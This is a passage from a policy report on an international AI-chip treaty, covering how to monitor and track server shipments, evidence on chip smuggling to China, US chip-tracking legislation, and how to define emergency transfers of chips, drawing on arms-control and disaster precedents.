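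Weighing is a good way to detect a missing server in a crate, but a poor way to detect one in a loaded container. A server weighs up to about 130 kilograms, so removing one reduces the weight of its crate by more than a fifth. A loaded container weighs about 16 tonnes, and a port that tolerated a 5 percent error would accept a difference of 800 kilograms, about the weight of six servers holding 48 H100s in total. A correct weight is also weak evidence by itself, because a thief could replace the missing servers with sandbags.

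Late arrivals are a useful warning only if someone checks for them at every stop. One container holds 640 H100s, which could reach the Strict Threshold in about 18 days. If a container disappeared on the road on 19 March and its chips were put to use at once, they could complete a prohibited run around 6 April, six days before the container was due at B-03. But the port in State A would expect the lorry within hours. Each holder should therefore report to the monitoring body when it receives the cargo, and the body should call the last known holder if a report is more than a few hours late.

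### A port outside the treaty

State C hasn't joined the treaty, and the containers will stand in one of its ports for a day or more. Inspectors have no right to enter the port. State C also has no duty to protect the cargo or to report a theft.

Article VI might even forbid the stop in State C. Its presumption of denial covers "entities outside a Party State", which would include a terminal company there that moves the containers between ships. The drafters presumably had buyers in mind. The treaty should specify that a carrier or port holding sealed cargo in transit is not receiving a transfer. Otherwise, a strict reading could be used to refuse most routes with a foreign stop.

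Under the nuclear rule, State A would remain responsible while the cargo was in State C. This is sensible because State A chose the route, but its police can't search a warehouse in State C. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, in force since 1987, partly addresses this problem by requiring its members to obtain assurances about protection before they export nuclear material and to inform transit states in advance. For chips, the monitoring body could allow a stop in a non-member state only if that state had agreed in writing to keep the containers in a guarded customs area and to let inspectors look at the door seals.

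Customs officers in State C might still insist on opening a container. Inspectors at B-03 would then have to treat all 80 servers in it as untested and check each one, which would take about ten hours on four test benches. Seizure would be much worse, because a government outside the treaty would then hold up to 8,000 H100s, and the monitoring body could do little except report the seizure to the Executive Council.

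The simplest protection is to avoid State C. The whole cargo weighs about 150 tonnes, which two large freight aircraft could carry. The flights would cost about $750,000 at $5 a kilogram. Leaving the servers idle for 24 days would waste between $2.7 million and $5.5 million, so the owner would probably rather fly them anyway. A treaty could make direct flights the normal route for large transfers between Parties and require the sender to justify any stop in a non-member state.

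### Smuggling through third countries

Most of the evidence on chips that travel through third countries comes from American export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have continued to move them there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the total through 2025 was 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 82 times the size of the example shipment.

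Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. One starts with chips leaving legitimate supply chains. The researchers added up alleged cases from indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this total because some allegations might be false or overstated, then raised it because most smuggling probably goes undetected. Their middle guess is that about a quarter is detected. This method gave an estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

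The other estimate starts with sellers in China. Multiplying the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, and allowing for buyers who bypass dealers, gives 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The agreement between the two estimates is only somewhat encouraging, because both use journalists' reports and their ranges are wide enough to overlap easily. Almost nine-tenths of the alleged diversions also come from two cases, those of Super Micro and of Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose chip imports Malaysia has been trying to trace.

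| Estimate | Period | Main method | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Dealers multiplied by sales | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | CNAS figure projected forward | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | Diversion and resale combined | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The first estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the second from an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS (2025) calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. NVIDIA has dismissed smuggling as "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell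 Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

*Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, uses trade records to trace 50 shipments of restricted NVIDIA chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth only about $13.4 million in total, because the report counted only chips that the available records named. It would miss servers that a smuggler described as ordinary computer parts.

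Comparing trade records from both ends of a route can reveal possible smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would produce a gap like this if traders hid the destination when the goods left Malaysia but declared them on arrival in China, where selling the chips is legal. There are also innocent explanations. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they sent them, so a server built in Malaysia and resold through Singapore could appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures as an export to China.

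The Megaspeed case shows how hard it is to track chips when each country holds only part of the record. The company imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips, but NVIDIA's own site visits found equipment equivalent to about 86,000, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. The remaining chips, roughly 50,000, may have gone to China or may be somewhere nobody checked. The US Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024, and Singapore asked for American help in September 2025 but said it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Prosecutors had announced no charges by mid-November 2026.

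NVIDIA's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, told two House committees on 1 December 2026 that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. According to Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat quoted in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026), Huang had accepted under oath by the end of the 11-hour interview that some NVIDIA chips had gone there.

Under a treaty, one office would hold the sender's list, the route and the receiver's count, so it should find a discrepancy of 50,000 chips within weeks. This would work only for countries that had joined, and smugglers would have a strong reason to use countries that had not.

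### Trackers, seals and escorts

In August 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of AI chips that they thought at high risk of reaching China. The shipments included servers from Dell and Super Micro. In one 2024 case, investigators put smartphone-sized trackers on the shipping boxes and hid smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers. Smugglers knew about the trackers. One of Reuters' sources had seen pictures of resellers removing them, and court papers in a California case described a suspect warning another to look for them.

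Trackers like these are mainly useful for building a case against suspects. A treaty needs continuous information about cargo that is probably legitimate, and it could combine several methods to get it.

| Method | What it reports | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Container tracker | The container's position, sent over a mobile or satellite link | Other containers block the signal, someone jams it, or thieves leave the tracker behind |
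| Electronic seal | The time of every door opening | Thieves cut through another panel, or the battery dies |
| Escort | Anything the escorts can see | The cargo is deep in a ship's stack, or somebody bribes the escorts |
| Location check in the chip | The farthest the chip can be from a known server | The chip has no power or network connection |

A tracker reports where a container is, and an electronic seal reports whether its doors have stayed shut. Neither identifies what is inside, so the tests in Hall 2 are still needed for that. In this example, the monitoring body could fit both devices to all 13 containers and also hide a few small trackers among the 250 crates. The Parties would know about the hidden trackers but not which crates held them. A thief would have to search every crate or risk leading the police to the chips.

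A tracker that stops reporting is harder to interpret than one that reports a wrong position. A container near the bottom of a ship's stack may lose contact for days, which matters little while the ship is at sea and nobody can reach the doors. A four-hour gap in reporting on a road in State B is much more alarming. The monitoring body should therefore set a separate limit for each leg of the journey on how long a tracker may go without reporting, and send somebody to look when a tracker exceeds it.

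Escorts are most useful on the roads and in the ports, where thieves can get at the cargo. Two inspectors who stayed with the cargo for all 24 days would use 48 inspector-days, 12 times the four allowed for watching both ends of the trip. They would spend most of that time on ships, where they could see only the outside of a container stack. Local police could escort the lorries in States A and B, with one inspector in the convoy to check that the police weren't helping the thieves.

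### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

A location check uses the same signed challenge as the tests in Hall 2, but measures how quickly the answer comes back. The challenge comes from a landmark, which is a server at a known place. At the speed of signals in optical fibre, 200 kilometres a millisecond, a round trip of t milliseconds gives:

greatest possible distance = 200 × t ÷ 2 = 100 × t kilometres

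If a chip answers a landmark in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 500 kilometres of it, which rules out mainland China. Even if the signal travelled at the full speed of light, as it nearly does over a radio link, the limit would be 750 kilometres. Network delays, which a cheat can easily add, only make a chip seem farther away, because no answer can arrive sooner than light could have carried it. Each landmark's measurement gives a circle on the map, and with several landmarks, the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

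The method is good at identifying which country a chip is in but poor at identifying the building. Moving a server 20 kilometres from a declared site to a secret one adds only about 0.2 milliseconds to the signal's round trip, which ordinary variations in network traffic could hide. The method therefore suits export controls, which mainly concern whether a chip has left an approved country. For the treaty, inspectors would still have to check on site that the chip is at a declared facility.

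A chip in a crate has no power, so it can't receive a challenge, sign it or send a reply. None of the 8,000 H100s could respond from the packing in mid-March until the servers start up at B-03. A stolen chip wouldn't respond either if the thief kept it off the internet, so location checks can't replace a tracker during the journey. They can, however, set a deadline for the chips to respond from the new site. If all 8,000 chips responded from Hall 2 before packing and 7,960 responded from State B by the end of April, the monitoring body would know which 40 to look for.

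The check would be stronger if a chip stopped working after too long without a successful answer, because a thief could not keep using it offline. Article VII of the November draft allows for chips that the Executive Council can disable remotely. But NVIDIA has publicly opposed building "kill switches" into its products, and a government would hesitate to depend on chips that a rival could turn off.

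Reuters reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA had built an optional program that could estimate a chip's location from signal delays and would run first on its Blackwell chips. The company now has monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence, which appears to have grown out of the same work. MIT Technology Review asked NVIDIA about that software in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). An optional program does little against smugglers, because they can choose not to install it.

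### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would make some form of checking compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0, according to the legislative news site Legis1. The original version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on exported chips. The committee's March 2026 version gives the department a year and a wider choice of methods.

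The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) lists periodic audits at the buyer's site, certificates from an American company that controls the chips, and signal-delay checks through a landmark server. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that any one of these methods would be enough, and that "periodic" audits need not be random. An operator who knew the audit date could move chips beforehand. The draft also applies only to chips sent to or moved within a foreign country, so it would not cover transfers inside the United States, where most AI chips are.

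The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says that NVIDIA's staff told him in private that they could do it. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) notes that the staff put nothing in writing and that the company did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's claim is plausible, since the physics is simple and the chips already hold secret keys, but it is still one politician's account of private conversations.

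The bill's supporters have tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. A June 2026 amendment by Huizenga (2026), a Republican congressman, took a slower approach, starting with an assessment of possible mechanisms. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, an article republished by the Office of Senator Banks (2026), said that the Senate's version would include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Tim Scott, the last senator whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach three export-control bills. The Chip Security Act is probably one of them, but Congress had not yet passed the package. Even the 180-day deadline would put the first requirements well into 2027.

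### The H200 and a compulsory detour

In January 2026 the United States tried to control chips by dictating their route. Until then BIS, the American export control bureau, had by default refused licences to sell NVIDIA's H200 in China. The H200 is as fast as the H100 but has more memory. Under the new rule, BIS reviews applications case by case for chips with a Total Processing Performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes the main conditions, including a ban on military use, a 50 percent cap on sales and third-party testing.

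An independent laboratory had to test the chips in the United States to confirm that they were no more powerful than the licence allowed. TSMC makes the H200's processor in Taiwan, so chips for Chinese buyers would have to cross the Pacific and come back. This route also took them through American customs, where the government could collect a 25 percent tariff it had imposed on such chips the same month.

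A compulsory stop gives the controlling government one reliable chance to examine the cargo. But testing at a US laboratory can't show what happens to the chips after they leave. Mills (2026) reports in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* that BIS approved H200 sales to a Chinese firm whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had links to a blacklisted fund. If that is right, the chips could have passed every test and still gone to the wrong buyer.

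The rule doesn't seem to have produced much trade at first. Reuters reported in January that Chinese customs authorities had told their agents not to let H200s in, and Mills writes that by May NVIDIA's forecast excluded all data-centre chip revenue from China. Faisal notes that Washington was still deciding on H200 sales case by case in early December 2026.

For a treaty, a checkpoint would be most useful where it replaced a stop in a country like State C. The monitoring body could keep permanent inspectors at a few ports and airports in member states and require large shipments without a direct route to pass through one of them. Sending every shipment through a checkpoint would waste time, because inspectors already test the servers at both ends.

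### The removal of Syria's chemical weapons

Moving 150 tonnes of servers between two cooperative states would be easy compared with the OPCW and United Nations operation to remove chemicals from Syria during its civil war. After a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The plan was to take them by road from a dozen storage sites to the port of Latakia, then ship them abroad to be destroyed.

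Several governments supplied the operation. Syrian forces packed the chemicals in sealed containers and drove them to the coast, partly in Russian armoured vehicles. The United States provided satellite trackers and China provided surveillance cameras. International inspectors checked the cargo at Latakia before Danish and Norwegian ships took it aboard. Warships from several countries, including China and Russia, escorted the ships. This arrangement would suit a chip treaty led by two rivals, since each would have some of its own equipment on the route.

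In late 2013, one declared site near Aleppo was too dangerous for inspectors to visit, so they gave Syrian personnel sealed cameras to film it. The inspectors then used the cameras' data to confirm where and when the footage was taken. The Syrian personnel chose where to point the cameras, but they could not easily have passed off footage from another place or time.

Syria's chemical shipments missed both deadlines. The most dangerous chemicals were due to leave by 31 December 2013 and nearly all the rest by 5 February 2014. The first ship didn't load until 7 January, and by the end of that month less than 5 percent had left. Syria blamed the fighting and asked for armoured covers for the containers and equipment to detect roadside bombs. The American delegate to the OPCW said these demands had no merit and accused Syria of stalling. The last chemicals left on 23 June, 138 days after the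 February deadline.

All the chemicals Syria had declared for removal eventually left the country and were destroyed on an American ship and at plants in several countries. But OPCW experts began finding gaps in the declaration in 2014. In April 2017, a sarin attack in Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and a joint UN and OPCW investigation held the Syrian government responsible. Seals and trackers could account only for chemicals Syria had declared, just as a chip inspectorate could follow only servers it knew about.

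The delays would be more dangerous with chips, because servers that stop for a month on a supposedly unsafe road could be running in a nearby building, whereas chemicals in a sealed container don't become a weapon by themselves. If State A reports that the road to the port is blocked, the treaty should require the convoy to return to A-14 or go to the nearest declared facility, where inspectors can check the seals while the two states agree on another route.

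## Emergency transfers for safety or security

Paragraph 6 allows a Party to transfer chips immediately, without prior approval, "for safety or security reasons", as long as it notifies the monitoring body "as soon as practicable" and the body can check the move afterwards. Neither MIRI draft defines either phrase. Under a broad reading, State A could empty Hall 2 tonight, give "security" as the reason and report the move next week.

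A workable definition must specify which dangers count, who may invoke the exception, when the first notice is due, how many chips may move and where they may go. "Security" is the hardest term to define because it could mean the security of a building or national security in the broadest sense. The notes on If Anyone Builds It say that gathering chips in declared facilities would make it easier for other Parties to destroy them if a Party persisted in breaking the treaty. A Party expecting this could call it a threat to its security and disperse the chips first. The definition should therefore state that measures the treaty authorises do not count as security threats.

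The exception also conflicts with two other provisions. Article VI of the September draft bans unauthorised transfers with no exception for emergencies, so an evacuation in good faith could comply with Article V and still violate Article VI. Paragraph 7 of Article V forbids Parties to destroy chips without oversight. If an armed group were a few hours from A-14, State A could legally load servers onto lorries but could not destroy the ones it had to leave behind, even though destroyed chips would be much better for the treaty's purposes than captured ones.

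### How long it takes to empty a hall

In the planned move, technicians unplug about one server every two minutes. If crews working in shifts kept up that pace day and night, they would clear all 1,000 servers in 33 hours. This estimate is optimistic because each server has a dozen or more cables and weighs about 130 kilograms, so the crews need lifting trolleys. Wheeling out whole racks would save time, but a rack of four servers weighs perhaps 700 kilograms with its cabinet, which is manageable on a level floor with wide doors but dangerous on a ramp.

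Newer machines provide the same capacity in fewer, heavier pieces. One of NVIDIA's 72-chip racks weighs about 1.4 tonnes and has the capacity of 180 H100s, so 45 racks would match Hall 2. The racks are liquid-cooled, so before moving one, technicians have to close the valves, disconnect it from the building's cooling system and drain the coolant. If this and the loading took three hours per rack, four crews would need about a day and a half for all 45.

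The table compares these times with the warning that each danger usually gives.

| Danger | Usual warning | Servers that crews could remove from Hall 2 | Better first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire in the building | Minutes | None | Cut the power, get people out, guard the site afterwards |
| River flood | Hours to several days | A few to all | Move equipment upstairs, or out if the whole building may flood |
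| Burglary | None | None | Guards, alarms and a quick count |
| Unrest nearby | Hours to weeks | A few to all | Switch off and guard, unless capture is likely |
| Air attack | Minutes to a day | None to about 720 | Get people out and copy the data elsewhere |

Fires and air attacks can destroy chips, which harms the owner but doesn't help anyone train a forbidden model. Burglary, unrest and invasion can put working chips in the hands of someone outside the treaty. The case for an emergency transfer is therefore strongest when capture is likely and there is at least a day to act. With less time, more chips could be destroyed than moved. Ten people, each taking five minutes per server, could wreck a hall of about 1,000 servers in a little over eight hours.

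Many emergencies disrupt a site's power or internet connection without endangering its servers. When Hurricane Sandy flooded lower Manhattan in October 2012, water in the basements knocked out the pumps that sent diesel to generators on higher floors. Staff and customers at one data centre carried fuel up 17 flights of stairs to keep it running, while the servers stayed dry. During the unrest in Kazakhstan in January 2022, the government shut down the internet, which took the country's bitcoin mines offline. The mining machines were almost certainly safer switched off indoors than being moved by road.

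Theft usually gives no warning. In the winter of 2017 to 2018, thieves took about 600 bitcoin-mining computers from data centres in Iceland, and the police never recovered the computers. Guards might have helped, but an emergency transfer could only have followed the burglary. By then the owner would have had time to hire more guards and give ordinary notice before moving the remaining computers.

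### The fire in Daejeon

A lithium-ion battery exploded at about 8.20 pm on 26 September 2025, starting a fire at South Korea's National Information Resources Service, a government data centre in Daejeon. Contractors had been moving ageing batteries off the server floor as a precaution, according to Uptime Institute's *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder* (2025). Firefighters needed about ten hours to control the main blaze, which flared up again two hours later. The fire destroyed all 384 battery packs, according to The Asia Business Daily's *384 Battery Packs Destroyed in NIRS Fire... Government Work Networks 'Paralyzed'* (2025).

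Nobody could have carried servers out of that data center during the fire. The temperature inside reached 160°C, and the fire took 22 hours to put out completely, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of South Korean government services go offline following data center fire*.

Moving most of the equipment would also have been unnecessary. The centre housed 647 government systems. The fire directly damaged 96 of them, according to Lee (2025), *South Korean government struggles to restore services after data centre blaze*. By 7 a.m. on 28 September, less than 35 hours after the explosion, workers had removed the burnt batteries, repaired the air conditioning and restarted more than half of the network equipment. They also had 763 of the 767 core security devices back online, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer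 Systems*. Crews working at full speed would have needed about as long just to empty a hall the size of Hall 2. Officials still expected the full recovery of services to take weeks.

For a chip treaty, the risky period would begin after a fire like this was out. Doors and cameras may no longer work, and contractors carry away wreckage for weeks, so someone could remove working chips along with the burnt ones. Paragraph 7 helps because damaged chips still count as working ones. Inspectors should watch the exits as soon as firefighters allow it.

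Some equipment may have to leave a damaged site, but rarely within hours. After a fire destroyed one of its data centres in Strasbourg in March 2021, OVHcloud moved servers out of a neighbouring building over the following weeks. An operator in that position has time to give notice, although the monitoring body should be willing to shorten the 14-day notice period.

### The strikes in the Gulf

In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Six months later, it said that it could not restore data held only in one of its three Emirati zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Neither AWS nor the press has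 reported how many AI chips the buildings held.

The drones came the day after the United States and Israel launched their first strikes on Iran, according to *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article. Crews who started at the first news of war and had a full 24 hours could have removed about 720 of the 1,000 servers in a hall like Hall 2. But few managers would have ordered the removal before anyone had attacked a data centre, and if they had, the lorries would have been on the road during the attack. Switching the servers off would have protected them from power faults but not from explosions or water.

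Moving the chips in time would have saved valuable property but helped AWS's customers less, since they mainly needed their data and somewhere else to process it. Most of them resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Ukraine's PrivatBank similarly moved the contents of 3,500 servers to the cloud in less than 45 days, according to Amazon. Neither operation would have been a transfer under the treaty, because the chips stayed where they were.

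In July 2026, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). By then the danger had been obvious for more than four months, long enough for nine consecutive 14-day notice periods. A treaty could reasonably treat the first days of a war as an emergency, but an owner who still wanted to move chips in May should have to give notice. A government might also protect the chips where they are. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates is considering underground data centres.

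### Missiles in a crisis

START I, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, had a very generous emergency rule. Article XIV (US Department of State, *START Treaty*) let either side scatter its mobile missiles, submarines and bombers in an "operational dispersal", with no limit on how many weapons took part, how often it happened or how long it lasted. The US Department of State's *START Treaty Notification Protocol* required the dispersing side to announce the start within 18 hours and give its reasons. That side could suspend inspections and nearly all its notices during the dispersal.

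In a separate statement, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements*, the two sides limited dispersals to a "time of crisis", when a side thought it had to act to keep its nuclear forces from being destroyed, and agreed that "in practice they will occur rarely". This limit would have been hard to enforce, because the dispersing side alone decided when a dispersal began and ended. The other side could also suspend its own obligations without declaring a dispersal, as an American analysis republished by the Federation of American Scientists explains.

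Most of the safeguards applied after the dispersal ended. Within three days, the dispersing side had to resume its notices and supply the information it had withheld. Inspections could resume after four days. During the first 30 days, the other side could make two extra requests for weapons to be displayed in the open, where its satellites could count them. A side could not claim to have eliminated missiles while inspectors were away, and the permanent monitors stayed at the missile factories throughout.

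START I was much stricter about exercises, which a side could plan. It allowed no more than two exercise dispersals of mobile missiles in two years, each lasting up to 30 days. If the other side had already chosen a base for certain inspections, no exercise dispersal could start there until the inspectors had finished. After a dispersal, inspectors could visit up to 40 percent of the bases involved.

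The generous crisis rule made sense for missiles. Each side wanted the other to believe that some of its weapons would survive a first strike, and hiding them helped. Hiding missiles also didn't create more of them, and monitors at the factories would have noticed new ones. AI chips, however, can train models while they are hidden. If a powered building were ready, 8,000 H100s could complete half of a prohibited training run in 18 hours, before a START-style notice was due. They could complete almost three full runs in the four days between the end of a dispersal and the return of inspectors.

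A chip treaty should therefore leave out START's right to suspend inspections but copy several of its other rules. An announced inspection should go ahead unless the inspectors can see the flood or fire for themselves. No Party should get credit for chips it says were destroyed while inspectors were absent. After an emergency, the monitoring body should have extra inspections that don't count towards any annual limit.

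### Five milligrams of saxitoxin

The Chemical Weapons Convention's exception for saxitoxin, the shellfish poison, is much narrower than START's rule. Well-documented delays prompted it. In September 1998 the OPCW brought together scientists and officials to discuss the 30-day notice rule. OPCW's *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin* (1998) reports that nobody could predict when a poisonous algal bloom would occur, but that deliveries of the toxin to testing laboratories, which had once taken days, could by then take six or eight weeks. Thirteen scientists signed a statement that the notice period "puts at risk human lives".

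They suggested that amounts below 5 milligrams would meet urgent health and research needs. The exception adopted in 1999 set a limit of 5 milligrams but did not cover research in general. Under it, the sender no longer has to wait, but the inspectorate still learns of every shipment.

The 5-milligram cap suits ordinary use of the toxin. One supplier sent it in 360-microgram units, so a shipment at the cap could hold 13 of them. That amount is still dangerous, since adults have died after swallowing as little as 0.5 milligrams, according to OPCW's *Saxitoxin Fact Sheet* (2014). But collecting enough for a weapon would be slow. In one experiment, researchers processed about 8 tonnes of clams to get one gram, the equivalent of 200 shipments at the cap.

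National rules had to change too. American importers would have gained little if they still had to give their own government 45 days' notice. BIS's *Restrictions on activities involving Schedule 1 chemicals* requires only three days' notice for small medical shipments of saxitoxin. Parties to a chip treaty would similarly need to change the reporting rules they impose on their companies.

The closest equivalent for chips is an urgent repair. If a server at a hospital fails, its owner could immediately send a replacement with up to eight H100s, provided that the origin and destination are both declared facilities and the monitoring body receives the serial numbers before departure. Eight H100s would take four years to reach the Strict Threshold. Paragraph 6 currently covers repairs and disasters in one sentence, but they should be separate exceptions, because repairs need a low cap and an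 evacuation may involve thousands of chips.

### A narrow exception or a wide one

Governments and owners have good reasons to want a wide exception. Nobody can list every danger in advance, and officials facing one may have to act before an inspectorate could agree that it qualifies. Hall 2 alone contains $250 million of equipment. If chips attract attacks, moving them may also protect the people who live nearby. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supported the American military. A government that expected to lose its chips to a neighbour's army might refuse to join a treaty that required it to leave them in place, or might move them anyway and stop reporting.

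The argument for a narrow exception is that the state claiming an emergency controls most of the evidence for it. It could exaggerate a threat or start a small fire, move the chips, and report the move a week later. Inspectors would then have to prove that the official who ordered the move had acted in bad faith and not out of fear. If several sites declared emergencies on the same day, the inspectorate would not have enough people to follow every lorry. A state planning to leave the treaty could use emergency transfers to gain a lead of several days.

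An attack on declared sites gives a state a real reason to keep its chips' new location secret, which also gives a dishonest state a very good excuse for hiding them. Inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the strikes of June 2025. The November draft by Scher and colleagues creates another difficulty because it requires emergency notices to go to the Executive Council as well as the Coalition Technical Body. If the United States or China had carried out the attack, or was an ally of the attacker, State A would be telling that country where the chips had gone.

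The Council could instead receive the reason, the number of chips and the region, while only the monitoring body's duty officer received the address. If State A did not trust that officer either, it could send a digital fingerprint of the address, calculated together with a secret random number, and reveal the address and the number three days later. Anyone could then repeat the calculation to confirm that State A had not changed the address. But this would not show that the chips were there. Letting two inspectors travel with the cargo, without telephones, would be more useful.

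The most promising compromise is to accept many kinds of danger as grounds for an emergency transfer but put strict conditions on the move itself. Inspectors can establish where the chips went and whether anyone could have used them there, though they may never be able to determine how frightened an official was.

### Refuge sites and other limits

The most useful condition would be for each Party to declare a refuge site that inspectors visit before any emergency. The site could be an ordinary warehouse with strong doors, installed cameras and a small electricity supply. A 50-kilowatt connection could run only five of the 1,000 servers, and their 40 chips would need 292 days to reach the Strict Threshold. Compliance with the duty to keep evacuated chips switched off would then depend less on trust. A cheat could bring in generators, but running all the servers would take several generators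 the size of shipping containers, and the cameras would record their arrival.

A refuge should be close enough to reach in an hour or two and far enough away to escape the same flood or explosion. Several data centres could share one to keep the cost low. In a war, an attacker may know where the refuges are, so Parties could declare more than they need and tell only the monitoring body which one they are using. If the road to every refuge is closed, the chips could go to another declared facility in the same country, where inspectors already work. A move to any other place should be a last resort, and the Party should have to explain it.

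Size limits are less helpful. START I allowed each side to have no more than 15 percent of its road-mobile launchers, or five if that was more, outside their bases for relocation at one time. A similar percentage would be far too high for chips. If a Party owned a million H100s, even 1 percent of them could complete a prohibited run in 28 hours. A limit of 40 chips would be safe but would let a Party move only five servers away from a flood. The monitoring body should instead watch larger transfers more closely, and a Party should be able to move only the chips that are in danger.

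The first message should be short enough to send before the first lorry leaves. It should state the site, the danger, the number of chips, the destination and the name of the official responsible. START I allowed 18 hours for this notice, but it also required each side's permanently staffed centre to acknowledge ordinary notices within one hour. A chip inspectorate could staff a similar office around the clock. The Party could then check the evidence and the full list of serial numbers and send them within 24 hours.

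Each large site could keep a locked emergency kit of electronic seals, trackers and tamper-evident cameras. These would record the evacuation even with no inspector present, although someone would still have to test the servers later. The kit would also need regular checks, because a flat battery during an emergency would be hard to tell apart from sabotage.

Finally, evacuated chips need a deadline for returning to a declared facility. START I's crisis rule had no deadline, but the treaty's 30-day limit for exercises would be reasonable here. The chips can't always return to the same building in that time, since Amazon's damaged sites were still offline after six months. They should therefore go to any declared facility within 30 days, under the ordinary rules, unless the monitoring body agrees to an extension.

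Together these conditions would give the following definition:

| Question | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Which dangers count? | Fire, flood, structural failure, attack or likely capture, if outsiders can check the evidence; never an inspection or a measure that the treaty authorises |
| Who may invoke the exception? | A government duty officer named in advance; a site manager may move chips only within the site's perimeter |
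| When is notice due? | Before the first lorry leaves or, if communications fail, within an hour of their return |
| How many chips may move? | Only those in danger |
| Where may they go? | A declared refuge or, failing that, another declared facility in the same country |
| What if they can't leave in time? | The Party may destroy them to prevent capture, and must film the work and keep the remains |

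### An evacuation of Hall 2

Suppose that on 8 March, a week before packing is due to begin, engineers find a leak in a dam upstream of A-14 and warn that the dam could fail within two or three days. State A's nearest refuge, R-2, is a warehouse on high ground 60 kilometres away with a 50-kilowatt power supply. The procedure could run as follows, with times counted from the duty officer's decision.

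| Hour | Action | What the monitoring body receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The duty officer declares an emergency and telephones the monitoring body | The site, danger, number of chips, refuge and officer's name |
| 1 | The body acknowledges the call and sends inspectors to R-2; the chips in Hall 2 answer a signed challenge before technicians cut the power | A list of the chips present |
| 2 | Crews begin to carry servers past a sealed camera at the loading dock | An image and a serial number for each server |
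| 5 | The first of 13 lorries leaves with 77 servers; another follows about every two and a half hours | Each lorry's position and the state of its seal |
| 12 | Inspectors reach R-2 | Their checks of the seals that have arrived |
| 24 | State A sends its full report | The dam engineers' warning, the serial numbers on each lorry and the number of servers still in Hall 2 |
| 37 | The last lorry reaches R-2, and inspectors seal the doors | A count of the servers and a reading of the electricity meter |
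| 72 | State A proposes a date and place for the chips' return to a declared facility | A plan to approve or reject |

Any inspectors stationed at A-14 would watch the loading for as long as it was safe to stay. The drive to R-2 takes about an hour and a half, so the monitoring body should call the police if a lorry is more than an hour late. The 616 chips on one lorry would need 19 days to reach the Strict Threshold, which leaves time to find the lorry if the search starts that evening. The body should also phone the dam's operator itself and check satellite images, since State A might have invented the leak.

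If the danger were an approaching army instead of a dam, the duty officer would have to decide early how many servers the crews could save. With ten hours' warning, they could remove and load about 240 onto lorries. Ten people would need a little over six hours to wreck the remaining 760, so they would have to start well before the last lorry left. Crews should use separate doors and cameras for the two jobs. Otherwise, State A could later claim to have wrecked a server that had left on a lorry.

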